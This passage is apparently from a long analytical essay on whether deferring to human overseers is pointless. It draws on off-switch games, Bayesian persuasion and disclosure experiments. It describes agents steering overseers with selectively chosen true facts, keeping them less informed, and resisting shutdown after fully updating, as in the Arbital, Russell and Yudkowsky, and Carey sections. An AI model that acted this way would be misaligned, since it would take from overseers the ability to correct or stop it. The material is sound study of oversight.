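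| Features shown | Same list for every home | Chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.3917 |
| 3 | 0.5754 | 0.2494 |
| 5 | 0.4729 | 0.2048 |
| 10 | 0.3851 | 0.1603 |
| All 43 | 0.2363 | 0.2363 |

The fixed list in this comparison is a good one. At each step the designers add the feature that most reduces the average loss, given those already on the list, so they don't waste room on both the number of bedrooms and the number of rooms. The list begins with the home's size, the type of building and whether the owner also owns the lot. To choose features for a single home, the algorithm adds them in the same way, but uses only the loss for that home.

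Choosing ten features separately for each home cut the loss by 58% compared with the fixed ten. A single chosen feature did nearly as well as ten fixed ones. The ten chosen features also did better than all 43, which is harder to explain. With no limit on the number of features, the algorithm stopped when the next one would do harm. It showed a median of 25 features, and the loss fell to 0.1322.

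Trying to infer more from a summary than it stated did not help with these homes. Guo and Spiess simulated a sophisticated reader, who makes such inferences, for up to three features. With three, her loss was 0.2637, slightly worse than the naive reader's 0.2494. She did better than the naive reader on artificial homes generated from her own model of the housing market. Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to errors in that model, since real homes don't follow it exactly and she relies on it more heavily than the naive reader does.

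### Why 43 true facts can be worse than ten

A true fact can make someone's picture of a case less accurate if it leads her to a reasonable but wrong inference. Guo and Spiess give an abstract example that can be adapted to houses. Suppose a third of homes have only a leaky roof, a third have only a damp cellar, and a third have neither fault. A naive buyer is looking at a home with neither. If she is told nothing, she puts the probability of each fault at 1/3, and her squared error is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If she learns only that the roof is sound, she raises the probability of a damp cellar to 1/2, and her error rises to 0.25. Learning that the cellar is dry too would reduce her error to zero, so the example counts against partial disclosure, not full disclosure.

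A reader who knows all 43 features of a Minneapolis home can still misjudge its price, because the features account for only about half of the variation in prices. Some homes are worth more than a reader would estimate from their features, and others less. If a home is worth more, the algorithm can leave out features that would lower the reader's estimate, and it can identify them because it has the true price. Guo and Spiess attribute the result to weakly related features, which add noise to the price estimate. These features do add noise, but the same feature can improve the estimate for one home and worsen it for another, and the algorithm needs the price to distinguish the two cases.

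Their other results support this reading. None of the fixed lists they report did better than showing all 43 features. A simple rule that picks the features furthest from average for each home, without using the price, had a loss of 0.4596 with ten features, which is worse than the fixed list. However, this rule also ignores how features overlap. If the algorithm had been designed only to match the best price estimate that the 43 features allow, showing all of them would have left no error.

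People who worry about steering often measure it by how far a summary moves the overseer from the verdict she would have reached by reading the full file. By that measure, some of the most helpful selections in this exercise would count as severe steering, because they move her far from her full-file estimate and towards the truth. The full file itself leads her to undervalue some homes and overvalue others, depending on which questions the survey included. Showing her everything in the file is still a way of selecting facts, and an overseer who insists on it is relying on whoever decided what went into the file.

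Often she couldn't use the whole file anyway. In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) considered letting some participants read ten restaurant reviews in full, but people in their pilot studies found that too overwhelming.

### What the reader adds

The housing exercise compares one summary with another. If the algorithm decided alone, its loss would be zero, since it has the price and all the other features. Letting the reader decide raises the loss to 0.1603 with ten chosen features and 0.3851 with ten fixed ones. Choosing the features well reduces the loss, but letting her decide is still worse than letting the algorithm decide alone.

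Hsu and Tan found a similar gap with real people. They trained a language model to predict a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews, then picked out a few sentences that led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Participants read these summaries for pairs of restaurants with equal ratings so far and guessed which would be ahead after 50 reviews. The model was right for 85.5% of the pairs, whether it used the summaries or the full reviews. People were right 54.7% of the time with these summaries, and did no better than chance with random sentences, an ordinary summarizer's choice, or the sentences that weighed most in the model's own prediction. Letting the readers decide instead of the model would have lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

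Private information could still make it worthwhile for a human overseer to have a say. Guo and Spiess give this as a reason for showing people facts instead of a recommendation, because a hiring manager can combine the facts with what she knows about the team and what she wants from a candidate. The housing exercise leaves this information out. Guo and Spiess prove that private information never increases a sophisticated reader's expected loss, whatever the selection rule, but they can't extend the proof to naive readers.

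In the leaky-roof example, suppose the algorithm reports a fault if there is one and otherwise reports nothing. A naive buyer has checked the roof herself and found it sound. When the algorithm reports nothing, she doesn't realize that the cellar must be dry too, and now suspects it is damp. Averaged over the three kinds of home, her inspection raises her expected loss from 0.074 to 0.083. The first reply to the pointlessness argument relies on the overseer's own knowledge, but that knowledge can make her decisions worse if she ignores how the agent selects its facts.

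### The assumption of shared goals

Two algorithms designed to help the reader may still show her different things. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a person who gradually learns how much weight each feature deserves. A patient algorithm shows her the more informative features even though she misjudges them at first, while an impatient one may stick to features she already weighs about right.

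Replacing the human reader with an AI system would not remove the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that true statements alone can shift the conclusions of language-model agents.

Guo and Spiess show that selection can help a reader a great deal. In the housing exercise, though, it helps because the algorithm has the right price and selects features to lead her to it. If someone entered a wrong price for a home, the same procedure would pick out true features that led her towards that price, and she would see nothing unusual in the ten features. An algorithm aiming to make her overpay could also use the procedure with a higher target price. People who call deference pointless can accept every number in the exercise, because they are concerned with agents that can't be trusted, and Guo and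 Spiess assume one that can.

The researchers prefer showing items from the file to having a language model write a summary, because the model might get facts wrong. They acknowledge that a designer with other aims could still deceive the reader by holding back the most relevant information. They suggest that showing unaltered facts may lead to reasonable decisions even when the two sides' preferences partly differ, but they leave that case to future research.

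## The file deletion game and the value of a veto when goals are shared

In the housing exercise, the reader had no information that the algorithm lacked, so letting her decide could only reduce accuracy. A veto should be worth more when the overseer has information that the agent needs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the simplest case of this kind. An agent considering a single action can act at once without consulting the overseer, switch itself off for a result of 0, or propose the action and wait for her answer. The action is worth some amount U to her, positive or negative. Only she knows U, and the agent's sole goal is a good result for her.

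Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, when the booking is worth 30 on average, and no 40% of the time, which gives 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

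For any rational overseer, the general formula is

value of the overseer's say = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

If the agent would otherwise have acted, the overseer's veto prevents the bad outcomes, and if it would otherwise have done nothing, her approval adds the good ones. Neither can make the agent worse off, so an agent that shares her goals never gains by bypassing her. If it thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible, it does strictly better by waiting for her decision.

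The advantage of asking can be small, though. In another version of the example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so booking at once brings 40 and asking brings 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. If Rob confused yes and no 2% of the time, asking would bring about 39.7, less than booking at once. Neth adds that some agents, such as those that give special weight to the worst case, may prefer not to learn what people want.

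An overseer who makes mistakes also weakens the case for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. An agent that is certain what its overseer wants does best to wait only if she never decides wrongly.

### Old computers and new code

The overseer in this game knows everything the agent knows, as well as her own wishes, so she never has to rely on a summary. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, each side sees something the other does not. In the paper's main example, an overseer wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent's code is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or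 modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Both sides want the same result, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Overseer's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. An agent deciding alone can expect (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 from running legacy code and (−5 + 5) / 2 = 0 from running modern code, so its average is 0.5.

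If the agent always waits but tells the overseer nothing about the code, she can base her decision only on which version she has. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff across the two versions is 1.

They do better still if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She again refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do if the agent can't send her a message.

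Now suppose the agent adds one true word, "legacy" or "modern", to every request. She can then approve the code that suits her system and refuse the rest, which gives an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2.

| Arrangement | Expected result | Value of the overseer's say |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| The agent always waits and tells her nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| The agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 | 1.25 |
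| The agent always waits and names the code type | 2 | 1.5 |

The one-word summary steers the overseer as strongly as any summary could, because changing the word reverses her verdict, whichever version she has. But the agent doesn't know her version, so it can't tell which word will get her approval. The argument that deference is pointless assumes the agent can predict the verdict each summary will produce, but that assumption fails in this game.

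### A request as a warning

When the agent asks only about modern code, its request reveals the code type, but the overseer would answer the same way without that hint. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which the overseer does need such a hint. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken, and she puts the chance of a broken one at 30%. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked her.

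If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she will refuse. Each request reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot thinks there is an even chance that its operator wouldn't want to stop the grab anyway. Compared with never asking, this shared understanding raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. However, Tong's robot can't cancel the grab itself. If it could, cancelling would be better than asking, unless operators of the other kind gained more than 200 from a grab with a broken bracket. A more cautious robot could therefore achieve much of the 96 gain without any veto. The warning also works only if requests are rare, because the operator learns nothing from a request if the robot asks about every command.

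An overseer who ignores why the agent is asking can do worse when she knows more. In an example from the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a more detailed view of her own situation lowers the expected result from 1/2 to 1/3. With the rough view, she approves a group of cases, and the agent screens out the bad ones before they reach her. With the detailed view, she refuses a subgroup that is bad on average, including the good cases the agent would have let through. An agent that shared her goals would then have a reason to keep her less informed. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, similarly finds that even an optimal assistant may interfere with what a person observes.

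### When the agent need never wait

Suppose the overseer can send a message too, and tells the agent which version she has. The agent can then run only code that suits her system, for an average of 2, without waiting for her approval. Garber and colleagues prove this in general. They call the overseer's observations *redundant* if they add nothing to what the agent's own observations reveal about the state of the world:

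P(state | agent's and overseer's observations) = P(state | agent's observations).

If her observations are redundant, there is a best joint policy in which the agent never waits. The same is true if she has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, because she can then tell the agent everything she has seen.

This is the strongest formal support for the claim that deference is pointless, since it applies even to an overseer who never makes a mistake. The agent doesn't need her veto, but it does need her knowledge. If she hadn't told it her version, it would have averaged 0.5 instead of 2. The result also holds in reverse. If the agent can tell her everything, there is a best joint policy in which it always waits, so it makes no difference which of them decides when they want the same thing and can tell each other everything.

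Garber and colleagues assume that the agent and the overseer receive the same payoff for every outcome, that both know the rules of the game and reason perfectly, and that asking carries no penalty. To see how much depends on the shared payoffs, suppose the agent's copy of the payoff table contains one mistake, and values a crash at +5 instead of −5. The overseer tells the agent her version, so she has no private observations left. On version 1.0 the agent now runs modern code as well as legacy code, and the true average payoff is (3 − 5 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 0.75. If the agent let her make every decision and truthfully named the code type, the average would be 2. Letting her decide would therefore raise the average by 1.25, even though she has already told the agent everything she observed.

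### More messages, fewer requests

Garber and colleagues show that an agent doesn't always defer more as it becomes able to explain more. The table below simplifies an example from the full version of their paper and raises one entry from 3 to 4 to break a tie between two best policies. The agent sees which of three types of code it has written, the overseer sees which of four computers she is using, and all 12 combinations are equally likely.

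| Overseer's computer | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the agent can't tell her anything about the code, it does best to ask every time. She approves only on computer 4, and the average payoff is 90 / 12 = 7.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to a request, it uses them to distinguish code A from code B, where a wrong approval can lose 30. It runs code C without asking, because a mistake there loses only 3. The average rises to about 9.8. The agent could also ask about code C, but C would have to share a label with A or B, and the average would be slightly lower, at 9.75. With three labels, the agent again asks every time, and the average is about 10.3.

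The agent therefore asks the overseer less often with two labels than with none, but her say is worth more. An agent deciding alone would run only code C and average about 2.3. Her say adds about 5.2 to that average with no labels and 7.5 with two. Neither the number of requests she gets nor the share she approves is a good measure of what she contributes.

Giving the overseer better information can also reduce how often the agent asks. In a variant of the file deletion game, she at first knows only whether her system is some version of 1 or of 2, and the agent asks every time. When she learns the full version number, the agent does best by asking about only one of two code types, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

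### An agent that has learned all it can

An agent may also find out what the overseer knows without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged an important limitation of their game, which is that her use of the switch is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the lack of other sources as one of the conditions on which the result depends, along with an agent that isn't overconfident and a person whose decisions are reasonably rational.

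Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the objection. In its example, an agent thinks three accounts of what people value are equally likely. It begins to act on one of them and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that this account is wrong, but can't tell which of the other two is right. A compromise between them might serve both badly, whereas the programmers will pursue whatever they actually value. The agent may therefore prefer to be shut down, even if it thinks the programmers are less capable than it is.

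But the agent could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it has learned all it can about their values, and then act on what it has learned. It judges this better than leaving the matter to the programmers, so an agent that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown now. In Garber and colleagues' terms, it expects to make the overseer's observations redundant. Once it has done so, even a small drawback to asking makes waiting the worse choice.

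Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The example in the post is an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The agent is eager to learn the colour, but nothing it learns makes it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

Russell objected that such an agent is certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other goal. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless, it should propose it to the people in charge like any other action. Yudkowsky replied that the agent stops learning once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which doesn't require it to be certain of anything. He expects that any learning rule we now know how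 to write would by then have led the agent far from what people value.

Their disagreement is about whether an agent can end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that no evidence will correct. A fully updated agent has little need of an overseer unless its model can be wrong in this way, in which case it stops deferring while it is still mistaken.

### Wishes that nobody can write down

In the file deletion game, an overseer needs to tell the agent only one word before it can do without her. The manager who is considering a new hosting company has a harder task. If each of the 40 facts could turn out for or against the move, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations, and a complete instruction would have to give a verdict on every one. A simple rule might do this in a sentence, for instance if she would refuse any move that risked an outage and accept all the others.

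Many people don't have such a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person can't write down her own utility function correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats a person's preferences as messages to the machine, and considers options that she can't compare. Armstrong's billionaire hadn't yet decided what makes a charity good, so had no complete set of preferences to send.

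The agent could still learn from the overseer's answers. In routine cases it would soon predict them, and her veto would then be worth very little. In an unfamiliar case, she may discover what she wants only when she reads the proposal, so she couldn't have told the agent in advance. Her veto keeps some value as long as such cases keep arising. But the agent's summary may also influence what she discovers, which would make her answer a less independent check.

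### Insurance against a wrong goal

A better reason to keep the veto is that the agent's goals may be wrong in a way that no message from the overseer would correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's table mistakenly values a crash at +5. Once the agent knows her version, the average payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.875 if it decides alone, and 2 if she decides after it has truthfully named the code type. Letting her decide therefore adds an average of 0.125 per decision, even though nine times out of ten the agent has no mistake for her to correct. If the time she spent on each decision were worth more than 0.125, she would do better to let the agent decide.

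An agent with the mistake has no incentive to provide this insurance, because by its own table acting alone brings an average of (3 + 5 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 3.25, while letting her decide brings only 2. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) used a similar error to criticise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while still learning what they are.

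In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble. The gamble is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. One agent in ten has a sign error in its goals and believes the gamble is worth 54 to the people it would harm. It therefore gambles for everyone and ignores any instruction to stop. In 5% of cases the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever the person tells the agent to do.

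The result changes if programmers hard-wire the agent to stop when told. The person can then order the safe option and stop any agent that starts to gamble, for an expected result of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified part of the program and not on the agent's whole model of human values. But if the agent can bypass the point at which the person could stop it, the expected result is negative again.

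Nayebi makes deference a goal in its own right. In the one-step version of his model, the agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, and this score is weighted so heavily that no success at the task can make up for losing it. The agent therefore waits, whatever it or the overseer knows. In the file deletion game, always waiting lowers the payoff per decision by 0.75, from 1.75 to 1, if the agent can't describe the code. If the agent can name the code type, always waiting brings 2 and loses nothing, so an informative summary reduces the loss from guaranteeing deference.

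Nayebi's agent has a separate score for truthfulness, which ranks above success at the task. The agent earns the full score if everything it says is true, regardless of which true statements it chooses. An agent with a mistaken goal would still wait for the overseer's answer, but it could choose true statements that lead the overseer to say yes.

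## The prosecutor, the judge and the value of a veto when goals differ

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a courtroom example to show how far someone who always wants a yes can get with true statements. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge knows this. He can't lie to her, but he decides what evidence there will be. Here, the prosecutor stands for the agent and the judge for the overseer.

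The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation before he knows whether a defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge sees the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

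If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts. So she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

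He can't get more than 60, because a rational reader's beliefs after the report must average out to her belief before it. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, explains why: if she expected the report to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should be more confident already. With the prosecutor's best investigation, her belief in guilt falls to 0 in 40% of cases and rises to 0.5 in the other 60%:

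0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The judge convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If she convicts a share c of defendants, her average belief across all defendants is at least 0.5 × c. That average must equal 0.3, so c can be at most 0.6. To reach this limit, the prosecutor must leave her certain of innocence whenever she acquits and exactly undecided whenever she convicts. With 100 defendants, he would implicate 60. If he implicated one more innocent person, only 30 of the 61 would be guilty, and she would acquit them all.

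### Forty points for a judge who learns nothing useful

For each arrangement, the table gives the verdicts on 100 defendants.

| Arrangement | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides without a report | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The judge decides after the prosecutor's best report | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The judge decides after a complete investigation | 30 | 0 | 100 |
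| The prosecutor decides | 30 | 70 | 30 |

The prosecutor's report doesn't make the judge more accurate, since she is right 70% of the time with or without it. It changes many of her verdicts, but for every guilty defendant she now convicts, she also convicts an innocent one. Keeping the decision still matters, because the prosecutor would convict everyone and be right 30% of the time, 40 percentage points less often than the judge.

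In this courtroom, the prosecutor has to let 40 defendants go to keep his reports about the other 60 believable. The argument that deference is pointless assumes instead that, for each verdict, at least one true summary leads to it.

A sophisticated reader, who allows for how the reporter chose what to tell her, never does worse on average with a report than without one. For each possible report, she picks the verdict with the best expected result, and she can always choose the verdict she would have given without it. So whatever investigation the prosecutor designs, a sophisticated judge is right at least 70% of the time, and her say is worth at least 40 points.

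This guarantee depends on the judge knowing how the investigation is designed. Suppose she believes it implicates three in seven innocent people, when it implicates all of them. She then convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to a design and then reports the result truthfully, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If he could say anything once he knew the truth, he would call every defendant guilty, and a rational judge would ignore him. As Little proves, nobody can persuade a rational listener under these conditions, so the judge would again be right 70% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain the prosecutor more than theirs.

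In Little's view, models that assume the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance probably don't explain much of political campaigning, partisan media or lobbying. They may fit an AI agent somewhat better, because it applies the same trained reporting habits to thousands of cases. Its overseers could learn these habits from past summaries, but only if someone compared the summaries with the full files.

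### The verdict she would give without a report

The 40 points come entirely from the judge's willingness to acquit when she has no evidence. If 70% of defendants were guilty, she would convict everyone by default, and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate. She would be right 70% of the time, as often as if he decided, so her veto would add no accuracy.

The manager with 90 good proposals worth 1 each and ten bad ones worth −5 each is in this weaker position, since without information she does best to approve them all. An agent that wants them approved only has to keep her from learning anything useful. If each bad proposal is instead worth −12, carrying out everything would bring 90 − 120 = −30, so a manager without information would refuse everything and get 0. The best report for the agent would lead her to approve all the good proposals and, on average, three quarters of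 the bad ones, for a total of 90 − 7.5 × 12 = 0. Her veto is then worth 30, because without it the agent would carry out everything and leave her with −30.

If an agent always wants approval and reports as cleverly as the prosecutor, the overseer's veto is worth the net harm she would prevent by refusing every proposal. If the proposals together would do more good than harm, the veto is worth nothing. An overseer who distrusts her agent can therefore rely on her veto only where approving everything unexamined would do more harm than good.

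These figures assume that the prosecutor knows how much evidence the judge requires. Suppose half of all judges convict when guilt is at least 50% likely, the other half require 80%, and the prosecutor can't tell which kind he has. If he keeps his old design, only the lenient judges convict, and he averages 30 convictions per 100 defendants. He does better by implicating all 30 guilty defendants and, on average, only 7.5 of the innocent ones. Then 80% of those implicated are guilty, so both kinds of judge convict them, and he averages 37.5 convictions.

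A lenient judge is now right in 92.5% of cases instead of 70%, because the prosecutor had to allow for a stricter one. The strict judge gains nothing by her own standard, since his report again leaves her exactly undecided when she convicts. An overseer can therefore get a better summary when the agent doesn't know exactly what she wants, even if she adds no facts of her own. The benefit disappears once the agent has seen enough of her decisions to work out how strict she is.

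### A judge who takes the facts at face value

A naive reader, who ignores why the reporter chose these facts, doesn't have the sophisticated reader's guarantee. Suppose every defendant's file contains ten facts. If the defendant is guilty, eight are incriminating and two are favourable, and if the defendant is innocent, the reverse is true. The prosecutor may show the judge one fact, and it must be true.

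A naive judge treats this fact as if it had come up by chance. If it is incriminating, she puts the probability of guilt at

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%,

and convicts. Since every file contains an incriminating fact, the prosecutor always has one to show. She convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time, so her say is worth nothing. A sophisticated judge realises that he could have found such a fact in any file. She keeps her belief at 30%, acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If half of all judges were naive, the average would be 50%, and a judge's say would be worth 20 points.

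The naive judge would be right 80% of the time if someone really did pick the fact at random. So her way of reading evidence is harmful only when the person choosing it wants a particular verdict.

Now suppose the prosecutor must show three facts. He can find three incriminating facts in a guilty person's file, but only two in an innocent person's, so there he has to add a favourable one. A sophisticated judge takes even one favourable fact as proof of innocence. A naive judge who sees this mix from an innocent person's file puts the probability of guilt at 75% and convicts. Showing more facts therefore raises the sophisticated judge's accuracy from 70% to 100% but leaves the naive judge's at 30%.

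### Reading silence as bad news

In the three-fact case, the prosecutor gives himself away because he has run out of incriminating facts. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a reader can sometimes learn everything this way, even when the reporter is free to say nothing. Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, calls this "unraveling" and considers it arguably the best-known result about disclosing facts that others can check.

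Suppose an agent knows how good a proposal is on a scale from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. It can prove the score or stay silent, and it wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If it never proved anything, the overseer would estimate 5.5, so an agent with a score of 6 or more would do better to prove it. But then silence means that the score is between 1 and 5, and her estimate falls to 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 now has a reason to prove its score, which lowers the estimate for silence to 2, so an agent with a 3 does the same. In the end, the agent proves every score except perhaps a 1, and the overseer can infer from silence that the score is 1.

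If agents and overseers behaved like this, an overseer could let an agent with opposed goals choose which facts to report and still learn the truth. But this works only if she knows that the agent has something to reveal. Suppose that half the time the agent has no evidence about the score and can't prove that it has none. A silent agent might be hiding a bad score or might not know the score, so the overseer's estimate settles at about 4.6, and an agent with any score from 1 to 4 can safely keep quiet. The manager whose agent's summary doesn't mention outages has the same problem if she can't tell whether the agent looked for any.

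Limited space also provides an innocent reason for leaving facts out. A prosecutor who may show only one of ten facts must omit nine, whatever they are, so the judge can't treat the omissions as a sign that he is hiding something. An agent with room for only five of 40 facts has the same excuse for omitting the other 35.

Unravelling can fail even if the overseer knows exactly what the agent knows and the summary has plenty of room, because she can only say yes or no. In the example with scores, the agent gained from every rise in her estimate, but a prosecutor gains nothing from making the judge surer once she is willing to convict.

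Suppose there are ten equally likely cases, numbered 1 to 10, and the defendant is guilty in cases 1 to 3. The prosecutor knows which case it is, and he may be vague but must tell the truth. In cases 1 to 6, he says only that the case is one of the first six. The judge concludes that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and convicts. In the other four cases, he can't truthfully say this, so she acquits. He again gets convictions 60% of the time, but without committing to anything beforehand. Zhang credits Titova with proving in general that, when the reader has only two actions, a reporter who can be vague but not false may do as well as one who can commit to a design.

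Another outcome is also stable. If the judge treated every vague statement as a sign of innocence, the prosecutor would have to prove guilt whenever he could, and the judge would be right every time. How much an overseer learns may therefore depend on whether she routinely refuses when an agent is vague about something it could have stated precisely.

### Laboratory readers trust silence too much

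Real readers are often less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a simple game where senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their willingness to withhold it was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers' actions and beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about silence.

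A little trust is enough to stop the unravelling. If an overseer takes silence to mean a score of 3 when it should mean 1, an agent whose proposal scores 1 or 2 will keep quiet, and she will overrate those proposals by 1.5 on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. Feedback didn't help the participants in Enke's experiment, who were estimating averages from a selection of numbers, so whether it helps may depend on the task. Either way, an overseer gets useful feedback only if someone later finds out what her agent left out.

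Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested unravelling and the prosecutor's problem with 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. With no message, a receiver does best by always guessing blue, which is right two times in three. If the sender made the guess, they would always choose red and be right one time in three.

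Before the draw, the sender used sliders to set a reporting rule, such as always saying "red" for a red ball and saying it half the time for a blue one. The receiver saw this rule. In some sessions the rule always determined the message. In others it did so with a probability of 80% or 20%, and otherwise the sender chose the message after seeing the ball. The researchers also varied whether senders could lie. Senders who couldn't lie had to either report the true colour or send an empty message. Students played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the researchers analysed the last ten.

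They measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and an ideally rational receiver's guess. A correlation of 1 means that such a receiver could always tell the colour, and 0 means that the messages were no use to her.

| Chance that the announced rule produces the message | Lying impossible: theory | Lying impossible: observed | Lying possible: theory | Lying possible: observed |
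|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The top row is close to the two extremes in the theory. When senders had little commitment, receivers learned almost everything if senders could only hide the truth, but the messages were worthless if senders could lie. The bottom row repeats Kamenica and Gentzkow's example with a prior of one third. In theory, whether senders can lie shouldn't matter in this row. A sender who can't lie should stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that silence leaves the receiver exactly undecided and she guesses red.

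Few senders were this calculating. Those who couldn't lie revealed much more than was in their interest, and the observed correlation was more than twice as high as when lying was possible. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they could not commit to a rule. These senders disclosed good news because they could prove it, though they would have earned more by committing to a rule that hid it and made silence persuasive.

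The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to ban false statements but let the reporter choose which true ones to include. However, it depends on the senders making mistakes that an agent might avoid after learning from thousands of approvals and refusals.

The receivers made mistakes too. With full commitment, the correlation between the colour and their guesses was 0.68 where senders couldn't lie and 0.22 where they could, both below what an ideal receiver would have achieved. But their guesses followed the announced rule much more closely when it was certain to produce the message than when it probably wouldn't. Most guessed red once the evidence passed a threshold that differed from person to person. Senders therefore faced some of the uncertainty that leads a prosecutor to reveal more when he doesn't know how strict the judge is.

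Outside the laboratory, the same researchers cite studies of nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants, where unravelling also failed.

### How far AI systems move people

The senders in these experiments were students with a slider and three possible messages. An AI system can write any message, and two studies from 2026 measured how persuasive AI systems were. Both used political or charitable questions, not summaries of a proposed action, and neither measured whether people ended up with better answers.

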